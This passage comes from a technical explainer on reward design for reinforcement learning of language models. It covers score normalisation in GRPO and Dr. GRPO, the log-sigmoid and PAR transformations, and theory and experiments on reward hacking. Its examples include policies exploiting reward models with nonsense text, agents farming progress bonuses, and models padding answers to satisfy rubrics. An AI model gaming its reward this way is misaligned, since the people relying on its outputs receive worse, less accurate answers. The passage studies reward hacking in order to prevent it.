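*Just Enough Thinking* (2025) proposes adaptive length penalties, and *QLPO* (2026) uses weighted sampling to take length into account. A penalty that adapts to each problem could avoid the main flaw of applying the same penalty to every problem, but it would need a reliable estimate of difficulty. A low success rate may mean that the policy needs more tokens, or that it can't solve the problem at any length.

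An average can also hide the accuracy lost to a penalty. In the GDPO experiments, GRPO with an ungated length check barely changed DeepSeek-R1-7B's average over five mathematics tests but lowered its score on the AIME, the test that took the most tokens, by about 5 points. A developer who adds a length check should therefore track accuracy separately on the problems that took the most tokens before training.

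## Centring, scaling and bounding scores

Developers usually adjust scores before training on them. They may centre the scores by subtracting a baseline, divide them by a measure of their spread, or squeeze them into a fixed range. None of these steps reverses the order of two responses, but some change which policy has the highest average score, and training is meant to raise that average.

### What each transformation preserves

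Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the advantages, because the baseline rises by the same amount. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so scores of 7, 7, 8 and 8 have the same effect on training as 0, 0, 1 and 1. Adding a constant also doesn't change the best policy under a KL penalty, because it multiplies every response's weight, exp(score/β), by the same factor, which cancels out.

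Centring reduces noise. Suppose that a policy is right half the time and that an algorithm without a baseline scores right answers 1 and wrong ones 0. Each right answer moves the policy 0.5 units towards right answers and each wrong one doesn't move it, for an average of 0.25. Adding 100 to both scores leaves the average unchanged, but each right answer now moves the policy 50.5 units towards right answers and each wrong one moves it 50 units away from them. A few unlucky samples can then wreck the policy.

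Multiplying every score by ten makes the advantages ten times as large and the KL penalty relatively weaker, unless the algorithm standardises the scores.

The sigmoid, σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), is a curved transformation that the Bradley–Terry formula uses to turn a lead of d points into a chance of winning. Suppose one policy always scores 1 point above a reference response, while another is equally likely to score 4 points above it or 1 point below it.

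| Policy | Average lead over the reference | Average after the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 above | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| 4 above or 1 below | 1.5 | 0.63 |

The sigmoid keeps the order of individual responses but reverses the order of the policies. The right order depends on whether every point has the same value. If it does, as with money saved, the plain average is suitable. The average after the sigmoid estimates how often the policy would beat the reference, and it counts a narrow win almost as much as a wide one.

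GRPO's standardising does not undo the sigmoid's effect on the scores. In a group with leads of −1, 1 and 4, the middle response has an advantage of −0.16 without the sigmoid and +0.24 with it, so applying the sigmoid makes training raise that response's probability instead of lowering it. With pass/fail scores, the sigmoid leaves the advantages unchanged, because it can only shift and rescale the two values, and standardising removes both changes.

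These techniques are older than language models. DeepMind's first Atari-playing agents, in 2013, treated every positive reward as 1 and every negative one as −1, so that the same settings would work across games with very different scores. In Ms. Pac-Man, this made a pellet worth 10 points as attractive as a ghost worth at least 200. PopArt, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2016, instead rescales the values that the critic learns to predict, so a ghost remains worth more than a pellet. It adjusts the critic's last layer at the same time to keep the critic's predictions in the original units unchanged.

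### Dividing by the standard deviation

Within one prompt, GRPO's division by the standard deviation is an ordinary rescaling. But the divisor differs from prompt to prompt, so the division changes how much easy and hard prompts count. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* gives the exact size of the effect for pass/fail scores. If k of G responses are right, the update for the prompt is

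$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and s̄₊ and s̄₋ are the average directions that make the right and the wrong responses more likely. Without the division, σ² replaces σ. For groups of 16, the multipliers are:

| Right answers | With the division | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 15 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 4 or 12 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
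| 8 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

With the division, a prompt with a single right answer gets about half the weight of an evenly split prompt, and without it, less than a quarter.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out what each choice maximises. Without the division, training raises the policy's average success rate p. With the division, in large groups, it raises the average of

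$$2 \arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

The slope of this curve is 1/√(p(1−p)), so a gain of one percentage point counts for more on problems that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. Reinforcing only the correct answers and averaging the update over them comes close to maximising log p, which favours hard problems much more strongly. The table shows the value of one extra percentage point relative to its value at a success rate of 50%.

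| Success rate | No division | GRPO | Right answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 5.0 | 50 |
| 5% | 1 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 95% | 1 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

The choice can reverse the order of two policies, just as the sigmoid can. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time. Raising the first rate to 60% adds 0.20 to GRPO's objective, while raising the second to 9% adds 0.33. The second change scores higher under GRPO's objective, although it raises the success rate by only 7 percentage points instead of 10.

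Small groups weaken this preference for hard problems. If a problem has a 5% success rate, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no right answer and so provide no training signal. The division therefore raises the problem's weight, relative to one with a 50% success rate, by a factor of about 1.3 rather than 2.3.

### Is the extra weight a fault?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call the extra weight a difficulty bias. They propose Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which removes this division and another by response length. Their derivation shows that neither division belongs in an algorithm meant to maximise the average score, but it doesn't settle whether to use them for other goals.

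Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other goal, but they don't expect the choice to matter much in principle. A policy that always answers correctly is best under all these objectives. They compare the dispute to the choice between two standard loss functions for classifiers, neither of which is always better. A real model with limited capacity and training time may still have to do worse on some problems to do better on others, and then the weight the objective gives each problem matters.

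The main defence of dividing by the standard deviation comes from *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which shows that the variance of a prompt's scores limits how sharply the objective can curve as the model's parameters change. Where the objective curves sharply, a long step can overshoot. The division shortens steps on prompts that the policy solves about half the time, where the objective can curve most, and lengthens them on prompts that the policy nearly always solves or fails.

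Their proof gives GRPO a better guarantee than the same algorithm without division by the standard deviation, provided that the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. A pass/fail score has a standard deviation of 0.4 at a success rate of 20% or 80%, so the typical prompt must be fairly hard or fairly easy. The proof compares worst-case limits, so it doesn't establish that GRPO is faster in any particular run. It also assumes exact gradients, one correct response per question and no interference between prompts.

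Ge and colleagues found that, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, dividing scores by each prompt's standard deviation worked better than dividing by one figure for the whole batch or not dividing at all. The gain appeared in the middle of training, when prompts differed most in variance. With a 7-billion-parameter model, they found no statistically clear difference.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* applied its formulas to the recorded success rates of 215,608 mathematics problems and found that the division raised the share of the training signal from extremely easy or hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts, GRPO made progress on the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled. Progress on such prompts is useful if they are worth learning, but wasted if they are hard only because their reference answers are wrong.

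The case against the division is stronger when luck affects the scores. As *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) also notes, in a group of two, GRPO ignores how far apart the scores are. Suppose a model forecasts an event with a true probability of 70% and is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. One response gives a probability of 70% and another gives 99%.

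| Outcome | Score of "70%" | Score of "99%" | GRPO advantage of "99%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens (70%) | −0.36 | −0.01 | +1 |
| Event doesn't happen (30%) | −1.20 | −4.61 | −1 |

The honest forecast scores 0.78 higher on average, but the overconfident one scores slightly higher 70% of the time and much lower the other 30%. GRPO gives each small win the same weight as each large loss, so the overconfident forecast gets an average advantage of +0.4. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found this kind of overconfidence in models trained with GRPO on random outcomes. When the training didn't divide by the standard deviation, the models' predictions were well calibrated.

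Dividing is a poor default for judges' scores and forecasts, both for this reason and because it can magnify noise when scores are close. With exact pass/fail checks, whether to divide depends on which problems should count more.

### Dividing by response length

The original form of GRPO also divides each response's contribution to the update by its number of tokens. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1 and are 200 and 2,000 tokens long, each token has a weight of −0.005 in the short answer and −0.0005 in the long one, so training discourages each token of the long answer only a tenth as strongly. Among right answers, the same division favours short ones.

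Liu and colleagues argue that this may partly explain why responses grow longer during training, which other researchers often take as a sign that the model is learning to reason more carefully. They also found the same division in all five public implementations of PPO they examined, although the PPO formula does not contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pre-training, where it is harmless because every text block has the same length. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed.

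They compared the two algorithms on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a pass/fail check on mathematics problems. At first, reward and length rose together under both. Under GRPO, responses kept growing even after the reward's rise had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on five outside tests substantially shorter without reducing accuracy. A version of Llama-3.2-3B with extra training on mathematical text showed the same contrast. Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, so neither comparison isolates the effect of dividing by length, though that is the natural explanation for the shorter wrong answers.

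*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a test that changed one division at a time on a 1-billion-parameter model. After 80 steps on school mathematics problems, two runs of Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4%, and one run of standard GRPO reached 52.6%. The gap between the methods is about as large as the gap between two runs of the same method, and 80 steps may be too few for a length bias to build up.

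*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that noisier updates are a drawback of Dr. GRPO. Developers seem to disagree less about dividing by length than about dividing by the standard deviation. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists seven other methods that don't divide by length. The two divisions do unrelated things, so a developer can drop one and keep the other.

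### The log-sigmoid transformation

Scores from a reward model raise a different problem, because they have no natural ceiling. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a transformation for them by first stating what training should achieve. They want the policy to write responses in proportion to their starting probability multiplied by the chance that the response is good:

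$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\; P(\text{good} \mid x, y)^{1/\beta}$$

The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies π₀ by exp(u/β), so it has this form if the training score u is the logarithm of the chance that the response is good. Wang and colleagues call a response good if it would beat a chosen reference response. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the chance of that, so the score becomes

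$$u = \log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

where r and r_ref are the reward model's scores for the response and the reference.

Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Few people would notice the difference, and a reward model can hardly measure it, but the second response's raw score is 2.3 points higher. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by 10, while training on transformed scores multiplies it by only 1.01. With β = 0.1, the factors are about 11 billion and 1.09.

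The next table shows how much one extra point of raw score adds to the transformed score at different distances from the reference, first with the log-sigmoid and then with the plain sigmoid.

| Lead over the reference | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Under the log-sigmoid, raising a response's score by one point adds almost a full point of reward if the score is far below the reference, and almost nothing if it is far above. The reference therefore determines where training stops pushing the policy to improve. Wang and colleagues used a plain refusal as the reference for harmlessness. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting policy and used the estimated 85th percentile of the scores.

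The logarithm also gives a way to combine checks. If the judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given response, adding their transformed scores gives the logarithm of the chance that the response is good on both. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being good on each, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores add up to the same total, but the transformed scores favour the balanced response, which has an 81% chance of being good on both, compared with 45% for the other.

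Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO on scores from a 220-million-parameter reward model. Transformed scores led to higher win rates over the starting policy than raw scores did at every KL divergence they tested, whether the judge was a larger reward model or a prompted language model. The policies trained on transformed scores also relied less on writing in lists and telling users to consult a professional, both of which the reward model scored too highly.

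Centring alone made no difference, as expected mathematically, and the log-sigmoid alone made results worse. Without centring, a raw score of 0 has no fixed meaning across prompts. On one prompt, it may be far below the scores the policy's responses already get, so the transformed score flattens too early. On another, it may be higher than the policy can reach.

### Preference as Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, which they revised in 2026, propose two design principles. The score used in training should have a limit, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), applies a plain sigmoid to the centred score:

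$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{(m)}\big)$$

The M references are responses from the starting policy to the same prompt. The result is the reward model's estimate of the average chance that the new response beats one of them. At the start of training the lead is close to 0, where the sigmoid is steepest, so the policy learns fast. The curve flattens as the lead grows. Raising the lead from 4 points to 8 adds 4 points to the raw score but only 0.018 to the reward under PAR.

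Fu and colleagues tested several other curves. Centred versions did better than uncentred ones. With a curve that started flat and then rose abruptly, win rates were lower early on and the policy later exploited the reward model. One reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten.

Bounding the score also affects PPO's critic, which learns by minimising the squared difference between its prediction and the return (the total reward from a given token onwards). If a raw score jumps to 25 when the critic predicts 5, the squared error is 400. Under PAR, scores lie between 0 and 1, so such jumps cannot happen. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, the critic's error was smaller and steadier with PAR. Their code standardises the advantages in each batch, so large raw scores couldn't make every update larger. The harm from large scores more likely came from the critic's poor predictions,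 which lead PPO to credit the wrong tokens.

They support this with a theorem. If each token's reward is between −1 and 1, the variance of the return satisfies

$$\text{Var}[G_t] \le \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here G_t is the return from token t, and γ is the discount factor, which makes each later token's reward count slightly less when it is below 1. Fu and colleagues set γ to 0.999, which puts the limit at one million, far too high to explain anything. With γ = 1, a common choice for language models, there is no limit.

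A much better limit holds without any discount. PAR pays its score once, at the last token, and a number between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 1/4. The KL penalty adds a small charge at every token. If the logarithm of the probability ratio stays within ±k at each of T tokens, the whole return lies in a range of width 1 + 2βkT, so

$$\text{Var}[G_t] \le \frac{(1 + 2\beta k T)^2}{4}$$

With their β of 0.005, k = 1 and 500 tokens, the limit is 9. The argument applies equally to any other score between 0 and 1, so it supports having a limit but not using the sigmoid in particular.

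### Why normalising doesn't stop exploitation

Fu and colleagues compared PAR with seven other methods on Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, which they trained with PPO for one pass through the data. They used DeepSeek-V3 to compare the trained models' responses with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions. The win rates below are adjusted for response length.

| Method | Win rate | Length compared with the starting model |
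|---|---|---|
| PAR (centred sigmoid) | 70.8% | 1.3 times |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 1.3 times |
| Averaging the weights of five reward models | 60.7% | 1.2 times |
| Centred log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1.7 times |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2.2 times |
| Running standardisation | 0.03% | 3.5 times |
| Clipping to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3.4 times |
| Regularised reward model | 0.0% | 2.1 times |
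| ODIN (separate length score) | 0.0% | 4.1 times |

A win rate near zero means the policy has collapsed. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, one policy trained on raw scores wrote about "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "celestial gardens".

Standardising and clipping did not stop the policy from exploiting the reward model. Running standardisation subtracts the mean of recent scores and divides by their standard deviation, so the highest-scoring response stays on top even if it exploits the reward model. Clipping does set a limit, but the limit rises with the running mean, which goes up as the policy learns to exploit the reward model. Fu and colleagues separately tried a fixed ceiling of 5 points, which did reduce exploitation.

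Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest score seen so far and divides by the range. At any given moment this is also just a shift and a rescaling, so something else must explain why it works. The KL penalty may be the reason. If the scores span 20 points, dividing by 20 has the same effect as raising the penalty coefficient β from 0.005 to 0.1. Fu and colleagues found that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 with raw scores also improved the win rate.

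The same reasoning applies to PAR. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 0.25, so at the same β the penalty has at least four times as much influence as with raw scores. Some of PAR's lead over raw scores may come from this greater influence rather than from the shape of the curve. Comparing policies at equal KL divergence, as Wang and colleagues did, would separate the two effects.

PAR leads min-max scaling by 3.8 points, although the abstract of an earlier version of *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* claimed a lead of at least 5 points over all competing methods. With 805 test prompts, sampling error alone is about 2 points. A clearer reason to prefer PAR is that its win rate stayed high during a second pass through the data, while those of min-max scaling and the averaged reward model fell.

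Levelling off may help because the reward model is less reliable when a response has a large lead over the reference. The model's predicted chance that a response would beat the reference matched DeepSeek-V3's verdicts up to about 80%, but the match weakened beyond that. An 80% chance corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points. Above that lead, the policy can gain at most another 0.2 under PAR, but its raw score can rise without limit.

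However, PAR doesn't correct a wrong ranking. Suppose that a good answer scores 3 points above the reference and a meaningless one that exploits the reward model scores 8 points above it. PAR converts these leads to 0.953 and 0.9997. With β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the meaningless answer's probability relative to the good one by only 1.6. With β = 0.005, the factor is about 12,000. A bounded score therefore works only with early stopping or a KL penalty strong enough to outweigh small differences near the top. Fu and colleagues recommend stopping around when the reward levels off, and they say PAR's main benefit is that the exact moment matters less. PAR did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run.

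### Smaller gains under GRPO

Fu and colleagues also compared PAR with raw scores on four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, using conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness data and GPT-5-nano as the judge. Under PPO, raw scores led to exploitation with Gemma2-2B and to collapse with Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, while training with PAR stayed stable for all three. Qwen3-4B-Base improved gradually with either score.

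Under GRPO, the differences were smaller. With Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate for raw scores fell from about 68% to 52% late in training, while PAR ended near 62%. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a reward model, beat both with about 74%. With Qwen3-4B-Base, raw scores finished slightly ahead, at 84% against PAR's 81%. Both Gemma models were fairly stable with either score.

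Two of the researchers checked the judge, GPT-5-nano, by comparing 200 pairs of responses themselves. They preferred the trained policy in 70.0% and 71.5% of pairs, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%, and agreed with its individual judgments about 75% of the time. All the pairs came from PPO runs with PAR on Gemma2-2B, so the check doesn't confirm the comparisons between methods. The experiments cover only conversation, and none of the models is large by current standards.

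Fu and colleagues suggest that PAR helps less under GRPO because GRPO has no critic to stabilise. GRPO's own division by the standard deviation is probably another reason. Suppose that four responses lead the reference by 4, 5, 6 and 7 points:

| Lead | PAR score | Advantage, mean subtracted only | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | −0.011 | −1.64 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.000 | +0.05 |
| 6 | 0.998 | +0.005 | +0.68 |
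| 7 | 0.999 | +0.006 | +0.91 |

The sigmoid has made the four scores almost equal, which should keep the policy update small. But GRPO divides by the scores' standard deviation, which enlarges the differences again, so the response with the highest raw score is still strongly reinforced. A developer who wants rewards to level off under a group-based algorithm should therefore leave out this division, as Dr. GRPO does.

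## How scores are exploited, and how to find out

Rescaling scores doesn't correct their errors, so a policy can still earn reward by exploiting those errors. Researchers have proved that this can't happen, or can't do much harm, under several sets of conditions, but language models rarely meet them.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the intended quality. They compare policies by their average scores, so a proxy can be hackable even if it ranks every response correctly. Suppose three responses have true qualities of 1, 0.6 and 0, and a reward function scores them 1, 0.3 and 0. A policy that always gives the second response has a higher average quality (0.6) than one that gives the first and third equally often (0.5), but it earns a lower average reward (0.3 against 0.5).

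| Policy | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Always writes the middle response | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Writes the best and the worst equally often | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A policy that switches from the middle response to the mixture raises its score but lowers its quality. Because a language model can mix responses in any proportion, Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that a safe proxy for the responses to one prompt must either be constant or equal the quality multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. This remains true if we consider only policies with high proxy scores or leave out the more random ones, because small mixtures are still possible.

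When the list of policies is finite, at least one non-trivial proxy is always safe. If a cleaning robot can only choose which rooms to clean, and the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, its owner can safely count each room as 1. If the last room is worth 3 instead, this count wrongly ranks cleaning the two less valuable rooms (worth 2.5 together) above cleaning only the most valuable one. A language model has no finite list of policies, because its probabilities can vary continuously.

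Training on a hackable proxy can still produce a good policy. In the example with three responses, the policy with the highest proxy score always writes the best response, so complete optimisation would do no harm. The definition also counts excellent behaviours that score badly and that training would never have discovered. *Correlated Proxies* calls the definition too restrictive because a proxy passes only if it matches the true reward up to scaling. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before deployment. This advice doesn't depend on the strict definition.

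### Bonuses that a policy can't farm

Developers often add small bonuses for progress, because a reward given only at the end provides little guidance. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm reported that an agent learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal rode in a loop instead, repeatedly collecting the progress bonus. Skalse and colleagues describe a better-known case from 2016, in which an agent in a boat-racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

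Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the bonus. Their remedy, potential-based shaping, gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For a language model, the state is the prompt and everything that has happened since. The bonus for moving from s to the next state s′ is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

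where γ is the discount factor. Over T steps, every potential between the start and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the discounted total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final state has a potential of 0, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does along the way, so they can't change which policy is best.

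An agent that repairs a program with ten failing tests might receive a reward of 1 for submitting a complete repair. An ordinary bonus adds 0.1 whenever a failing test starts to pass. The potential-based version sets Φ to 0.1 times the number of passing tests and γ to 1, so it also subtracts 0.1 whenever a passing test breaks. When the agent stops, it loses any bonus it has left.

| What the agent does | Task reward | Ordinary bonus | Potential-based bonus |
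|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs all ten tests and submits | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Repairs one test 50 times, breaking it in between | 0 | 5 | 0 |

With the ordinary bonus, the loop earns 5 and the finished repair earns 2. With the potential-based bonus, the loop earns nothing.

Without the deduction at the end, an agent that leaves nine tests passing keeps 0.9, which is ordinary partial credit and can change which policy is best. With the deduction, all responses to a prompt get the same total bonus when γ is 1. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so the bonus cancels out and has no effect on training. The bonus can help only when the algorithm assigns different advantages to different steps, as PPO can.

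Ng and colleagues also proved that, without knowing more about the environment, a developer can be sure of preserving the best policies only by using potential-based shaping, multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant. Any other change may make a worse policy the best one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by identifying all the changes that preserve the best policies in different settings. All these guarantees take the original reward as given, so if the ten tests are too weak to catch a bad repair, potential-based shaping preserves that flaw.

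### Why a KL penalty can fail

Developers also rely on the KL penalty to keep a policy close to behaviour on which the reward model is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this can fail when very large errors are too common. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the quality and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a large value falls more slowly than any exponential:

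$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{ax}\, P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } a > 0$$

Suppose that a share q of the starting policy's responses score above some high value t, and a new policy raises that share to p without changing anything else. The KL divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}} = p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

If p = 1/t, the average score rises by at least about 1 point. The table compares the penalty for a heavy tail, where q = 1/t³, with the penalty for a light tail, where q = e^(−t).

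| Score t | New share above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can gain a point in average score by exploiting the reward function once in a million responses, which adds almost no KL divergence. The other 999,999 responses are the same as before, so quality hardly changes. Replacing 1/t with 10/t would raise the gain to 10 points or more, and the KL divergence would still shrink towards zero. A policy can therefore have an arbitrarily high average score, a KL divergence near zero and no improvement in quality.

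Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises quality without limit. But real errors probably depend on quality. In one of their examples, quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Responses within 1 of the mean are scored with noise that has a standard deviation of 2, and all others are scored exactly. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores go almost entirely to responses within 1 of the mean. Kwa and colleagues say that the average quality of these top scorers approaches 0 as the score threshold rises. The limit is actually 1, because the better of the noisily scored responses are more likely to score high. This doesn't affect their conclusion, since quality still stops improving.

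Two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, were tested to see which kind of tail occurs in practice. Scores on 16,000 responses from a chat model looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. The larger reward model's scores on random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. An automated search for high-scoring strings found one so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35, while raising the average score by less than 0.03 points. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible strings, so there may be others that raise the score more with less divergence.

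The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist. In the table's middle row, the starting policy writes a response that exploits the reward about once in a trillion attempts, so training is unlikely to sample one unless easier exploits lead towards it. Limiting each response's score rules out heavy tails, but limiting only the average score leaves the problem in place. A limit can distort the goal, however. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that treats large and enormous losses as equally bad because both fall beyond the limit.

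### Quality rises, then falls

Policies exploit reward models even when large errors seem to be rare. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this exploitation develops. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model instead of annotators. They trained other reward models on its labels, optimised against those models, and tracked the gold-standard score.

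The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, it followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α measures the early gain, and β measures how quickly errors use it up. Both depend on the size of the proxy reward model and its training data, and they take different values for the two methods. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-N formula gives:

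| KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 0 |

The peak is at d = α/(2β). Halving β doubles both the peak's distance and its height, so a more accurate reward model lets the developer optimise further. But the proxy score alone doesn't show where the peak is.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues didn't find an explicit rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. It adds that other researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a reward model. The original experiment is also limited because the gold reward model is still a reward model, and a policy can get worse in ways that neither model detects.

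Kwa and colleagues ask why quality fell if reward models have light tails. They think errors depend on quality, so responses with large positive errors also tend to be bad. Another possible reason is that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones Kwa and colleagues tested.

Not every flawed proxy leads to this result. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built imperfect rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. In some earlier experiments, quality collapsed suddenly while the proxy kept rising, so a smooth curve fitted to the early part of a run may not predict the collapse.

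### Rubrics that reward saying more

A policy trained on a rubric can exploit either the judge that applies it or the rubric itself. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO in separate runs on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies applied the same rubrics but was not used in training.

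Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

When the judges erred, they passed responses that met only part of a criterion (36.0% of cases), credited claims that a response had only implied (34.6%), or accepted something related but less precise (29.4%). The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but in almost the same proportions.

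Some of the errors attributed to the strong judge may be the panel's. On medical responses marked by experts, the strong judge scored 80.2 for agreement, and the panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9. Requiring all three members to reject a criterion makes the measure more conservative but doesn't remove mistakes they share.

The strong judge also gave better results on HealthBench, the medical test with expert-written criteria. With the weak judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain (Mahmoud and colleagues state a quarter). With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

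They then asked whether the responses had improved overall. For the medical run with the strong judge, the panel compared responses from before and after training. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
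|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics may explain the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria for what to include, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for what to avoid, including factual errors, carried 8.6%. A response that meets another fifth of the inclusion criteria, by weight, gains 18% of the available points, about twice what it could lose by failing every criterion for what to avoid.

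Training shifted the responses in the direction these weights favour. The share of inclusion criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Average response length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

This evidence is correlational. Among responses to the same prompt, those that met more inclusion criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contain more incorrect claims (0.20), but not a higher share of incorrect claims (−0.01). The policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly by making more claims. To show that the weights caused this, researchers would have to retrain the model with the criteria rebalanced. Each configuration also had only one run.

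The ratings also deserve some caution. Under the instructions for judging without a rubric, the judge had to rate conciseness and score long lists with several errors below shorter, accurate responses. Other judges might have been less severe, but a fall of nearly 3 points in conciseness is hard to dismiss.

On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating without rubrics fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effects there to HealthBench's better balance, with 22.5% of its weight on things to avoid. But that balance can't explain the smaller fall, because the policy never trained on HealthBench's criteria and the rating doesn't use them. The result also makes HealthBench a weaker outside check on other rubrics, since its score rose while the rating of the same model's responses fell.

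### Wider effects of hacking in coding environments

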